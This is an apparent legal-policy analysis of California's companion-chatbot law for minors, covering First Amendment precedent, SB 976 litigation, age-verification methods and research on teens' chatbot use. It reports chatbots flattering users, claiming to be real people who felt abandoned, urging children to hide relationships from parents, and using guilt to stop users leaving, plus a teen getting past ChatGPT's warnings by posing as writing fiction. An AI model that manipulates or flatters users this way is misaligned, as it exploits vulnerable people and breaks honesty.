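The restriction in the advertising row covers data, but a rule about data can also be a rule about speech. In Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions to market medicines to those doctors. Vermont allowed many other uses of the same records, so its law singled out marketing. Adam's Law restricts the use of a child's chats for advertising and most other purposes, so it looks more like a real privacy law than Vermont's did.

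### Where the content rules go beyond unprotected speech

**Sexual material.** California's Penal Code treats material as obscene only if, taken as a whole, it appeals to the prurient interest, depicts or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The First Amendment doesn't protect such material even for adults, so the main difficulty with the obscenity clauses is practical, because a court would have to decide whether "the whole" is one reply or a conversation of several hundred replies.

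The clauses are harder to defend where they cover invented people. In Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on realistic sexual images of minors made without any real child, because the ban also covered images that were not obscene. The state could much more easily defend applying the clauses to a sexual deepfake of a real classmate, because the deepfake harms that classmate.

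The adult definition of obscenity combines oddly with clause x. A chatbot may describe an explicit but not obscene encounter between two adult characters to a 16-year-old without violating clauses iii or iv, but clause x bars it from chastely telling the same teenager that it has fallen in love with her. Ginsberg would probably have supported a ban on the explicit description but not on the declaration of love.

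Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects someone who encourages a suicide. The exception for incitement to lawless action fits such speech poorly, partly because suicide is not itself illegal in California.

In McCollum v. CBS (1988), a California appeals court dismissed a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne, whose songs include "Suicide Solution." The court found that the lyrics did not call for any immediate act and that listeners understand songs figuratively. Osbourne was also singing to the public at large, whereas a chatbot addresses one person and may have a good deal of information about that person's state of mind.

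Courts reached different results in two later cases involving that kind of private pressure. William Melchert-Dinkel, a Minnesota nurse, posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged strangers to kill themselves. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court held that the state could punish him for "assisting" a suicide, even if he used only words. But it struck down the parts of the law against "advising" and "encouraging" suicide, which could also apply to people who merely expressed support for a person's choice. In Massachusetts, 17-year-old Michelle Carter pressed her boyfriend by text and phone to go through with his suicide when he hesitated. The state's highest court upheld her manslaughter conviction in 2019, treating her words as part of the crime.

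A chatbot that urges a particular depressed child to attempt suicide resembles Carter much more than Osbourne. The comparison is incomplete because Carter was a person whom a court could find reckless, but I expect few judges would protect the chatbot's reply. The Minnesota decision is a larger problem for clause i, which uses the same verb as the Minnesota law, "encouraging." But that decision does not bind California, and it concerned criminal penalties under a law that also covered adults.

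Clause i also extends well beyond suicide, to encouraging a minor to drink alcohol or to cause anyone "severe emotional harm." A chatbot that supports a 17-year-old's decision to tell his devout grandmother he has left the church might be encouraging such harm, yet its advice would be ordinary protected speech. In Free Speech Coalition, the Court also held that speech cannot be banned merely because it tends to encourage unlawful acts.

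An operator faces three different standards for suicide and self-harm, according to the text on GovBuddy. Clause i concerns "encouraging the child." The crisis protocol in section 21812(d)(1) concerns statements that "promote" suicide or self-harm content. Section 22602(b), which comes from SB 243 and also protects adults, says operators must have a protocol that keeps the chatbot from producing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content." Read literally, that could cover a summary of *Romeo and Juliet*, but a court would probably read it more narrowly, since the same sentence is about referring people in danger to a crisis line. Section 22602(b) would remain in force even if a court struck down all of Adam's Law on the grounds FIRE raises.

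**Flattery and claims of feeling.** A California Legislature staff analysis of AB 1064, the bill Newsom vetoed, shows why legislators think of flattery as a defect. It describes a user who told an OpenAI chatbot about stopping medication and having a spiritual awakening. The chatbot replied, "I am so proud of you," a response OpenAI presumably did not intend. The analysis also cites research on manipulation by models that developers optimize for user feedback. A model that learns from people's approval may learn to flatter them.

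That is a complaint about design, but clause xiii regulates what the chatbot says. A design rule would prohibit companies from training chatbots for minors on approval ratings or time spent. The July version's definition of sycophancy came somewhat closer to this than the final definition, which compares the praise with its context. If a chatbot calls a teenager's poem the best it has read, a judge must form some opinion of the poem to decide whether the praise is excessive.

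The rule on claims to be human has a better defense, because a state may punish deception in selling a product, and a chatbot that tells a paying customer it is a real girl misdescribes the product. The falsity of the claim would not be enough by itself. In United States v. Alvarez (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals, and a majority of the Justices refused to treat lies as unprotected simply because they are false. The defense is weaker when the chatbot voices a robot in a science fiction story that insists it has feelings.

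### What the courts have done with SB 976

California has already defended one law for minors as a regulation of design. In *Attorney General Bonta Secures Early Win Defending Law Protecting Children* (2025), the California Attorney General's office described SB 976 as a limit on "addictive design features." The law restricts feeds that use information about the minor or the minor's device to select other users' posts. It also sets defaults that parents can change, including a one-hour daily limit on such feeds.

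The trade association NetChoice challenged the law in 2024. Davila blocked the law's limits on notifying minors during certain hours and its requirement that companies report how many minors use their services. California did not appeal on either point. This is a bad sign for the notification default in Adam's Law, which applies at all hours, although parents can change it.

NetChoice appealed Davila's decision to leave some provisions standing. In September 2025, Judge Ryan Nelson wrote the opinion in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* for a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, which considered the law one provision at a time.

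The first default at issue hid the number of likes on a post from minors. Nelson held that this rule was content-based. A platform could show a minor the post, and presumably say that other people had reacted to it, but not say how many. Because the rule depended on the message, it faced strict scrutiny, and it failed because California could have encouraged websites to offer voluntary filters. EPIC, a privacy group that supported the state, notes in *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* that children, not their parents, would presumably control such filters.

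The second default made minors' accounts private, so only people connected to a minor could see or answer the minor's posts. Nelson found this rule content-neutral because a connected user could send any message that a stranger could. He concluded that it survived intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that teenagers who cannot perform for a worldwide audience will probably spend less time on the platform, which serves the state's interest in their mental health.

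The panel did not decide whether personalized feeds are speech. It said an algorithm is more likely to be expressive the more it carries out human editorial directions, and probably is not expressive if it only gives users what they appear to want. NetChoice has more than a hundred members but had described how only a few platforms worked, so it could not bring this claim for its members or show that the restriction was invalid across the internet. The panel also declined to rule on age assurance because that duty would not begin until 2027 and the Attorney General had not yet written the regulations.

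The ruling on like counts is the most damaging part of the decision for Adam's Law. A like count looks far more like a design feature than a sentence does, yet the court treated it as speech with a particular content. The like-count rule failed even though parents could turn the counts back on, and parents cannot waive the new law's rule on flattery. The ruling on private accounts helps California about as much as the like-count ruling hurts it, because it supports the time limits, which also apply regardless of what anyone says.

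FIRE could still argue that the time limits are content-based because of the products they cover. NetChoice made this argument against SB 976, citing the law's references to social interaction and its exemption for sites limited to commercial transactions or consumer reviews. Nelson rejected both points, reasoning that the law covered personalized feeds whether or not they served social interaction, and that the Supreme Court has long allowed laws to single out commercial solicitation. But he called the exemption "a close question."

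Adam's Law is more vulnerable on this point. Its definition depends on social capability, and its exemption for video game characters depends partly on topics such as mental health, which have nothing to do with solicitation. A court could hold that the exemption only identifies products that cannot act as confidants. But if the court agreed with FIRE, even the two-hour limit could face strict scrutiny. This seems to be FIRE's best way to challenge the time limits.

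### Davila's ruling on personalized feeds

After the Ninth Circuit's decision, Meta, TikTok and Google brought their own suits with evidence about how their feeds work. On August 5, 2026, Davila held that the companies were unlikely to show that personalized feeds are protected expression (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026).

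He divided the process of producing a feed into two stages. A company first removes or demotes posts that violate its written standards, such as hate speech. Its software then ranks the remaining posts by predicting how a user will respond to them. Meta's system, for example, estimates the chance that a person will like a post, comment on it or finish a video, and combines the estimates into a score. SB 976 restricts only the second stage.

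The companies said the ranking conveyed a message, roughly that the user would find these posts interesting. Davila answered that the feed was "merely a mirror" of the user's own perceived interests. By his reasoning, a company that shows someone a series of cat videos has decided to show whatever will interest the user and has left the software to work out what that is. It has no view on whether cats are good. Engineers had chosen the goal and built the system, but he did not think human involvement could make an unexpressive message expressive. He considered written standards different because they reflect moral judgments about what people should see.

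Davila also rejected the claim that SB 976 violates users' right to receive information. The companies relied on Playboy, the cable case, and argued that searching is a poor substitute for recommendations when so many posts are available. Davila replied that viewers in Playboy could not receive the blocked programs for much of the day, whereas minors can still find any post by searching.

EPIC (2026) welcomed the order, which cited its brief several times. It argued that the companies had tried to conflate removing hate speech, which is expressive, with maximizing engagement, which does not depend on what a post means. Mackey (2026) presented the opposing view of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*. He wrote that the litigation had largely focused on the companies' right to arrange posts, but that the law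 also "frustrates young people's ability to use the internet to its full potential."

EFF has the stronger argument about how teenagers discover posts, because searching works only for those who know what to look for. A gay 15-year-old in a small town may not know the name of the writer whose post would help him, and a recommendation could lead him to it. Davila addresses access to a known post but says little about discovery.

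The companies appealed and asked Davila to block the feed restrictions in the meantime, as MLex's *Meta, TikTok, YouTube ask judge to block California's addictive feed law* (2026) reported on August 11. Meta said the restrictions would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable," according to MediaPost's *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations* (2026). Davila refused again later that month, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports that he found the companies had not shown that complying during the appeal would cause them irreparable harm. EFF, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation filed their brief with the Ninth Circuit in mid-September. Davila stressed that his ruling was preliminary and that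 further evidence could change the result.

California can defend the flattery rule by arguing that a chatbot's praise, like a feed, reflects users' preferences rather than the company's views. A chatbot trained on users' approval may praise a poem because praise keeps people happy, even if the company has no view of the poem. But a feed arranges posts that other people wrote, while a chatbot produces new sentences, which mean something to the reader even if they also reflect what the reader wanted to hear.

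Davila's distinction between the two stages also weakens the state's case. The fourteen behaviors in Adam's Law look much like the written standards he considered expressive. They define which replies are harmful or inappropriate, and here the Legislature wrote them. If Meta makes a protected moral judgment when it bans hate speech, a chatbot company presumably makes one when it decides how affectionate a character may be with a teenager.

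YouTube challenged SB 976's one-hour limit, but Davila left it enforceable because he found that the feeds were not expressive. If a court holds that a chatbot conversation is speech, that reasoning would not support a time limit on it. California would then have to rely on Nelson's approach to private accounts and satisfy intermediate scrutiny.

### A three-hour war story

Suppose a 15-year-old boy spends an afternoon writing a war story with a chatbot. The chatbot plays an army sergeant, and the boy plays a young medic. In the third hour, another soldier in the story, a member of their unit, kills himself.

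Under the default settings, the chatbot must end the first session after an hour and stop for the day after two hours, so the boy would not get a third hour. The memory rule may damage the story even more. The exception for resuming stored conversations starts at age 16, so he may have to explain the plot to the sergeant again after each break. All three rules would apply in the same way if he were practicing algebra, so they are probably content-neutral.

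Suppose his mother has opened a linked account and lifted the limits. None of the fourteen clauses forbids the battle scenes, however bloody, because California did not repeat its 2005 attempt to regulate violence. The soldier's death does not violate clause i either, because a sad scene about a character does not encourage the boy to harm himself. That would change if the sergeant told the boy that the dead man had made the right choice and that the boy should follow him.

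An operator may find that line hard to see. Because the boy writes in the first person, his medic's statement that he cannot go on looks like a cry for help, and it might be one. Adam Raine's parents have said that their son got past ChatGPT's warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, at one point pretending he was building a character. A hotline notice would interrupt the story briefly. A cautious operator might instead block every mention of suicide in fiction, especially if it reads section 22602(b) literally. The law would then suppress a protected story that it does not prohibit.

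The sergeant's dialogue raises smaller problems. If he calls the medic the bravest soldier he has ever known, he is praising a character, and the praise may suit a scene in which the medic has just saved three people. If he says he is frightened, a reader would ordinarily think the sergeant is afraid, not that the chatbot is claiming to have emotions. Clauses vii and xiii do not mention fiction, so the operator has to make these distinctions itself. If the boy says he would like a war game for his birthday, the operator may show him a labeled ad for one that suits his age, but it may not save that interest to profile him.

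FIRE's most sympathetic facts in this example concern the time limits, which would cut off a teenager's creative work. FIRE's strongest legal argument is against the content rules, but those rules, properly read, would allow most of this story.

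## Age checks and the rights of adults

The 15-year-old in that example faces the time limits only if the operator knows or assumes he is a minor. To apply rules for minors, an operator must either find out how old its users are or treat all of them as possible children, so Adam's Law affects adults too. FIRE's November objection concerned what minors would lose, but the burden on adults could support a separate claim. The Supreme Court rejected such a claim in a 2025 case about pornography sites.

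### What an adult must hand over

If an operator checks ages, the information an adult must provide depends mainly on whether they open the chatbot in an app or a web browser.

| Method | What the user provides | Who sees it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device age signal | An age or birth date, entered when someone sets up the device | The operating system's maker; the operator gets only an age group | Someone enters a false date, or an adult and a child share the device |
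| Facial age estimate | A selfie or short video | The operator or a company it hires | The software misjudges people close to 18 |
| Identity document | A photo of a license or passport, often with a selfie | The operator or a company it hires | The adult has no document, or hackers steal the images |
| Cryptographic proof | Proof of age, given once to a trusted issuer | The issuer; the operator learns only whether the user is an adult | The user's state or phone does not support it |
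| No check | Nothing | Nobody | Adults get the minors' version |

The device signal comes from the Digital Age Assurance Act, which, as the Legislature passed it, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Companies such as Apple and Google must ask for the user's age but do not have to check the answer against a document. When someone downloads and opens a chatbot app, the developer must request the signal. Eichen and Leong expect that most operators will attach the age group to the user's account. The operator learns that the user is an adult, but not the user's name or birthday.

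If a developer has clear and convincing information that a user's real age differs from the age signal, the act requires it to rely on that information instead. A 12-year-old who borrows a parent's tablet and keeps asking for help with seventh-grade homework could therefore lose access to the adult version. An adult whose device sends a child's signal would have to correct the age on the device or show the operator in some other way that they are an adult.

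A California State Senate press release describes the law's age requirement as use of this "privacy protective age-bracket signal." That is accurate for apps but omits browsers, where the signal may not be available and the Attorney General's proposed regulations would reject a user's own statement of age. As a result, the app could rely on a birth date that an adult typed into a new phone, but the chatbot's website couldn't rely on the same date typed there. An operator could reduce the problem by letting app users sign in to the same account in a browser, but that would not help people who have no smartphone or don't want an account.

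Facial age estimates can be off by several years, so companies often ask for more proof from anyone who looks younger than about 25. A young-looking 20-year-old may therefore have to upload a license, which hackers could steal. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that hackers might have obtained the ID photos of about 70,000 users through an outside contractor that reviewed disputes about age. Cryptographic proofs, which the proposed regulations would also permit, avoid most of this risk because the operator never receives the document.

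An operator that checks nobody's age avoids these privacy problems, but the children's time limits apply to its adult users until it has "actual knowledge" that they are adults. If saying so in the chat doesn't give the operator that knowledge, an adult who wants a third hour must still prove their age.

### The objection on behalf of adults

FIRE has warned that age checks can force adults to identify themselves before they discuss private matters with a chatbot, and that some would rather say nothing. NetChoice, a technology trade association, made a similar objection to an Ohio social media law, arguing that the law made free speech depend on people's willingness to hand over sensitive personal data.

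The First Amendment protects anonymity to some extent. In McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995), the Supreme Court ruled for a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. Lamont, the case about communist propaganda in the mail, is closer to chatbots because it protected readers. The Court thought many of them would be afraid to return the required postcard. But those readers had to tell the government that they wanted the propaganda, while chatbot users usually give age-check information to a company. Many users have already given that company an email address, a phone number or a credit card. The device signal adds very little to that, but an ID check adds much more, especially for someone who would otherwise use the chatbot without an account.

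The objection to giving everyone the minors' version is that it limits adults to what is fit for children. In Butler v. Michigan (1957), the Supreme Court struck down a law against selling anyone a book that might corrupt minors. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that such a law would "burn the house to roast the pig." A chatbot that refuses to play a widow's late husband because the user might be 14 raises the same problem. California will answer that Michigan gave booksellers no alternative, whereas a chatbot operator can check ages and lift the limits for adults. The state's position depends on whether it may require those checks.

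### Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton

Texas House Bill 1181, passed in 2023, applies to commercial websites on which more than one-third of the content is "sexual material harmful to minors," according to Sidley's *Texas Age Verification Law Upheld*. These sites must verify that each visitor is at least 18, using a digital ID, a government-issued ID or transaction records such as mortgage or employment data. Neither the site nor the company that checks ages may keep the identifying information. Fines can reach $10,000 a day, plus up to $250,000 if minors get in because of the violation.

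The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult industry, sued before the law took effect. Federal judge David Ezra blocked the law, partly because there were "more effective and less restrictive" ways to protect children, as Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech* recounts. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, then upheld the age checks but not a requirement that the sites post health warnings. It reviewed the age checks only for a rational basis.

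On June 27, 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the age checks by 6 votes to 3, but under intermediate scrutiny. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, began with the state's power to keep sexual material from minors, who have no right to see what is obscene for them. He reasoned that this power includes ordinary ways of enforcing it, such as asking for proof of age, as shops do when they sell alcohol. Adults have a right to see most of this material, but not to see it without proving their age, so he concluded that the law burdened their speech only incidentally.

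Thomas rejected rational basis review because adults' rights were still at stake. He rejected strict scrutiny because it would cast doubt even on requiring shops to ask for ID before selling a pornographic magazine. Texas won fairly easily under intermediate scrutiny because shielding children from sexual material is an important interest and the law used established methods of checking age. Texas did not have to show that filters on children's devices would work less well. *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites* (Howe, 2025) quotes Thomas's description of proving one's age as a "modest burden."

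According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025), the majority applied a less demanding test to Texas's law than the Court had used in 2004, when it found that a federal law on sexual material online was probably unconstitutional. Thomas said the earlier law was different because it made posting the material a crime and allowed age checks only as a defense. He also thought the internet had changed too much for the older cases to settle the question.

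Justice Elena Kagan dissented, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson. In her view, strict scrutiny applied because the law burdened speech that adults have a right to see, and did so because of its content. She thought Texas might pass that test, since protecting children is a compelling interest and there may be no better method, but that the state should have had to prove it. She also rejected the comparison with showing ID at the door of a club, because a website may end up with a record of who looked at what.

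### Two readings of the decision

Judge Robin Rosenbaum of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, takes the narrow reading that Paxton covers only material the state may already keep from minors. She points to the Supreme Court's statement that Texas may require age checks because it has authority "to prevent children from accessing sexually explicit content." Most of what a chatbot tells a teenager is not in that category.

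On the broad reading, proving one's age online is now a minor and ordinary burden, whatever content is behind the check. Rosenbaum's colleagues Judges Elizabeth Branch and Barbara Lagoa applied the decision this way. Their reading has some support in the Texas law, which covers a whole site once a third of its content is sexual, so adults may have to show ID to read pages that the state could not keep from anyone.

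The narrow reading better explains why Thomas chose intermediate scrutiny. His argument started from the state's power to withhold the material from minors, and without that power an age check has nothing to enforce. But a court can apply intermediate scrutiny for other reasons, such as finding that a law is content-neutral. Paxton then still helps the state show that the burden on adults is acceptable, which is how the Eleventh Circuit used it.

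### Florida

Florida's 2024 House Bill 3 bars children under 14 from having accounts on certain social media platforms and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15. It covers a platform only if at least a tenth of its daily users under 16 average at least two hours a day on it. The platform must also select content by algorithm and have a feature such as infinite scrolling or autoplay. A federal judge blocked the law in June 2025. In November 2025, the Eleventh Circuit voted two to one in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Uthmeier* to lift that order during the appeal.

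Branch, writing for the majority, found that HB 3 was probably content-neutral because it applies regardless of what people post. She distinguished Brown because it concerned restrictions on content. She thought Florida probably satisfied intermediate scrutiny because it could reasonably conclude that voluntary parental controls were not working. She discussed Paxton only in a footnote answering the dissent's concern for adults. There she acknowledged that age checks burden adults, but cited the Supreme Court's view that the burden is modest and that checks using IDs or transaction data are legitimate.

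Rosenbaum argued in dissent that HB 3 is content-based because it singles out "social" speech, and that it would fail even intermediate scrutiny. She stressed that people use social media for politics and religion, and that some of the most important political writing in American history, including the Federalist Papers, appeared under pseudonyms. She also worried about what Florida might do with users' identities. For instance, investigators could learn that a critical account belongs to an international student and pass the name to immigration authorities. California's device signal largely avoids that danger because it contains no name, but an ID check in a browser still poses it unless the operator deletes the document.

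On October 14, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit decided the appeal and again ruled for Florida. It reversed the lower court's order, as Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban* reports. The court found that HB 3 affects speech but "likely does so in a content-neutral manner" (Buchanan, 2026, *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law*). It observed that the law is as likely to affect Truth Social as Instagram, as quoted in MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026). The next day, the court let Georgia enforce a social media age verification law, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Ga. Can Enforce Social Media Age Check Law*. The Georgia ruling may matter more for other states because the trial judge there had found the law content-based.

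These rulings do not bind courts in California, and the Ninth Circuit left the age-assurance question open in the SB 976 case. But Branch's reasoning would help California defend the weakest part of its definition. She treated "social" as a form of expression rather than a subject, because people can discuss anything on a social platform. A court could apply the same reasoning to a chatbot "capable of meeting a user's social needs." FIRE would need the court to prefer Rosenbaum's view.

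### Ohio

Ohio's 2023 law requires social media companies to get a parent's consent before a child under 16 opens an account. A federal judge struck it down in 2025, but the Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in June 2026 in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost*. California can cite the result, but each of the three judges wrote a separate opinion.

Judge Eric Clay found the law content-based, partly because it exempts comment sections on established news sites, and applied strict scrutiny, but he still upheld it. In his view, Brown concerned a ban on particular content that was supported by weaker evidence. He saw Ohio as responding to children's unsupervised use, which a parent's involvement would help to remedy. Judge Alice Batchelder doubted that the law was content-based but did not decide the question. She voted for Ohio because NetChoice had not shown how the law would apply across all the services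 it covers. Both judges held that NetChoice could not assert minors' rights, because its members profit from the use that the law is meant to limit.

Judge Kevin Ritz dissented. He agreed with Judge Clay that strict scrutiny applied but found that *Brown* required the opposite result. A parent can consent once and never look again, which does little about depression or lost sleep. A company also cannot easily tell whether the adult who calls its toll-free number is the child's parent. Two of the three judges applied strict scrutiny, and only one of them thought the law passed it. Legal scholar Clay Calvert called for a reversal in July in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal* (2026).

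The decision barely discusses adults. FIRE's page *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* objects that the law requires everyone, including adults, to verify their age. But as Batchelder noted, the statute does not mention age verification, and Ohio's lawyer told the trial court that companies could take users at their word. Clay also cited *Paxton* against Ohio's request for rational basis review, quoting the Supreme Court's statement that this test is only for laws that don't affect fundamental rights at all.

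### The Texas app store law

Another Texas law, the App Store Accountability Act, is the largest test so far of age checks for ordinary speech. Passed in 2025, it requires app stores to verify every user's age and to get a parent's consent before anyone under 18 downloads most apps, including Bible apps and newspapers as well as games. Lower courts blocked the law, but the Fifth Circuit put their orders on hold in June 2026. According to ITIF's *Amicus Brief to the Supreme Court of the United States* (2026), the Fifth Circuit treated much of the internet as commercial speech and applied a lax form of intermediate scrutiny. FIRE joined a coalition of groups making the same complaint about commercial speech, according to WLF's *Computer & Communications Industry Ass'n v. Paxton* (2026).

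On July 6, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to intervene, letting Texas enforce the law while the lawsuits continue. Its order was unsigned and gave no reasons, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores* (2026). The order doesn't mean the Court thinks the law is constitutional. When the Court let Mississippi enforce a social media law in 2025, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional, but he agreed with the outcome because the challengers had not shown that they needed relief before the case was over.

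The order still matters in practice for California. An adult in Texas may now have to prove their age before downloading a weather app, and the Supreme Court did not treat that as an emergency. California's device signal requires only an unverified birth date, so a challenge to it would probably not win relief any faster.

### Whether Paxton or Brown is closer

Paxton is clearly the closer precedent for the clauses on obscene and sexual abuse material. Minors have no right to receive this material, so the state may require age checks to keep it from them. The same would be true of an adults-only companion app that sells explicit role-play, although Adam's Law requires the check because the app is a companion chatbot, not because it is explicit.

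Brown is a closer precedent than Paxton for the clauses on flattery, simulated romance, and claims of a special bond or emotion. If chatbot replies are protected speech, a 16-year-old has some right to hear that a fictional prince loves her. California can't rely on Paxton for a milder test of those clauses, because Thomas's reasoning depended on the minor having no right to the material. The burden on adults is modest, but that doesn't resolve the minor's own claim.

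Neither case fits the clause on self-harm well. A reply that urges a child to attempt suicide may be unprotected, which would make it resemble the material in Paxton. But the state has almost as much reason to prevent that reply when the user is 30, and SB 243's suicide protocol already covers adults. An operator can stop its chatbot from encouraging suicide without knowing any user's age.

The Florida decision is a better guide to the limits on session length and daily use than either Supreme Court case. If the limits are content-neutral, Brown does not control them, and the state can cite Paxton to show that checking adults' ages is a reasonable way to apply them. The rules on memory and notifications are similar. The advertising limits fall under their own legal tests, and few adults would object to seeing fewer targeted ads.

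The age check is easiest to defend when it relies on the device signal, which is less intrusive than anything the Supreme Court approved in the Texas case. The browser check is about as intrusive as the Texas one but restricts access to far more protected speech, from tax advice to poetry. A challenger could also ask why California needs an ID or a face scan in a browser if it accepts an unchecked birth date on a phone. Intermediate scrutiny does not require the least restrictive method, but the state would still need a sensible answer. It might say that a parent often sets up a child's phone, while nobody supervises what a child types into a website.

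An adult who gets the minors' version has a stronger argument under Butler than under Brown. California would respond that the operator caused the problem by choosing not to check ages. Florida similarly argued that any burden on speech came from the platforms' own decisions, but the Eleventh Circuit still held that the First Amendment applied. The argument is stronger in California as long as checking ages is cheap and private, but it may be neither for a small company that runs only a website.

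## Whether the evidence and drafting would satisfy a court

FIRE's last premise is that Adam's Law would fail the constitutional test a court applied. That depends on the evidence as well as the test. California's evidence is good for the rules on self-harm, fair for the one-hour session limit and poor for the rule on flattery. Most of the experiments involved only adults, and the most serious evidence about minors comes from families' lawsuits, which consist largely of allegations.

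### What California would have to prove

California lost Brown under strict scrutiny partly because most of its studies showed only correlation. But courts applying that test do not always demand experiments. In Burson v. Freeman (1992), the Supreme Court upheld a Tennessee ban on campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place. The lead opinion applied strict scrutiny and relied on the long history of voter intimidation and on common sense. California would argue similarly about a chatbot that urges a child to attempt suicide, since no researcher could ethically expose children to one in an experiment.

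Intermediate scrutiny is easier to satisfy than strict scrutiny. In Turner, which concerned a requirement that cable systems carry local stations, the Court said the harm must be "real, not merely conjectural" and the law must reduce it in a direct and material way. Judges give weight to a legislature's reasonable predictions but still consider alternatives. In McCullen v. Coakley (2014), the Court struck down 35-foot buffer zones around Massachusetts abortion clinics because the state had not seriously tried milder methods, such as prosecuting people who blocked the entrances.

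A challenger will probably quote *Companion chatbots* (2026), the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for the bill's April hearing, which states that the full effects on people, "especially children," of turning to AI instead of human connection "are unknown." This uncertainty would hurt the state more under strict scrutiny than under intermediate scrutiny, which lets legislators act before the science is settled.

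### How many teenagers use chatbots

In a national survey that Common Sense Media published in 2025, roughly three-quarters of 13- to 17-year-olds had used an AI companion, and more than half did so at least a few times a month. The survey defined AI companions broadly. According to *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025), it included general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT if a teenager used them to share feelings or talk about the day. Common Sense Media had also sponsored AB 1064.

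Legislative staff relied on a lower estimate. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), written for a July hearing, cites a report by Minnesota's attorney general in which about half of teenagers had used companion chatbots, 24 percent at least weekly and 11 percent daily. Either estimate would persuade a judge that the issue affects many minors.

A less reliable figure in the record comes from the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which supported the bill and told both committees that 20 percent of students had "engaged in a romantic relationship with AI." The number seems to come from a 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, in which about a fifth of high school students said they *or someone they knew* had done so. The share who had done so themselves could be far smaller, since many students may know the same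 person.

### Tests with accounts posing as minors

Surveys don't show what chatbots tell children, so two advocacy groups tested chatbots directly. In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT and obtained harmful advice about drugs, eating disorders and self-harm. It also sent the same 60 prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's developer interface and rated 53 percent of 1,200 replies as harmful. The next month ParentsTogether Action reported on 50 hours of conversations between Character.AI chatbots and accounts registered to children. It counted 669 harmful interactions, about one every five minutes.

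These tests show that the products could produce the replies legislators feared. They are poor evidence of how often an ordinary child received one, because adult testers chose the topics and the groups, which both campaign for stricter rules, graded the results themselves. The companies have since replaced the models, and Character.AI no longer admits minors, so California would need newer tests to show that the problem persists.

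Forty-two state attorneys general wrote to AI companies in December 2025 about conversations that parents had reported. In some, a chatbot claimed to be a real person who felt abandoned, apparently to keep the child talking. In others, a chatbot told the child to hide a romantic relationship from their parents. The reports closely match several of the fourteen behaviors, but a list of complaints cannot show how common those behaviors are.

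### What experiments have found

Kim and her colleagues ran one of the few experiments with minors. Through an online research panel, they recruited 284 US children aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. Each child read two short conversations in which a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. In one, the chatbot speaks warmly in the first person, saying that it cares and will always be there. In the other, it is polite and supportive but points out that AI has no feelings.

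The children more often preferred the warm version. They rated it as more human-like and trustworthy, and felt closer to it (an average of 3.62 out of 5, against 2.83). Children who preferred it also had worse relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the plainer version or liked both. But the children only read the conversations, and the researchers did not track them afterward. Kim and colleagues showed that this style appeals to vulnerable children, which is a reason for concern but does not establish that it harms them.

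The larger experiments tested adults. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes the word-game trial and the study of goodbyes, which appear in the table below. Committee staff cited the study of sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user.

| Study | Who took part | Main result | Relevance to Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21-day trial comparing an AI companion with word games | 183 adults | No significant effect on social health; four weeks later, the games had proved more habit-forming | Weakens the claim that companion chatbots are inherently addictive |
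| Four-week ChatGPT trial by MIT and OpenAI researchers | 981 adults | Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent, but they had chosen how much to use it | Weak support for the daily limit |
| Study of how companion apps respond to goodbyes | Six apps, plus experiments with adults | Five apps used guilt or similar tactics, which kept people chatting | Strong support for the clause on discouraging breaks |
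| Sycophancy experiments in *Science* (2026) | Adults | One conversation with an overly agreeable chatbot made people less willing to repair a quarrel | Partial support for the clause on flattery |
| Trial of Therabot, a purpose-built therapy chatbot | 210 adults with symptoms or at risk | Symptoms improved more than among people on a waiting list | Counts against a broad rule on mental health treatment |

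A state can sometimes argue that whatever affects adults will affect children more. That is plausible for chatbots that make users feel guilty about saying goodbye, since a 12-year-old is probably easier to pressure than a 40-year-old. It is less convincing for loneliness, because teenagers' social lives differ so much from adults'. The null result from the word-game trial has the same limitation, and the trial's three weeks may be too short for dependence to develop.

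### Studies over longer periods

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and sustained use was associated with lower well-being. Heavier users reported less in-person contact, which accounted for most of that association.

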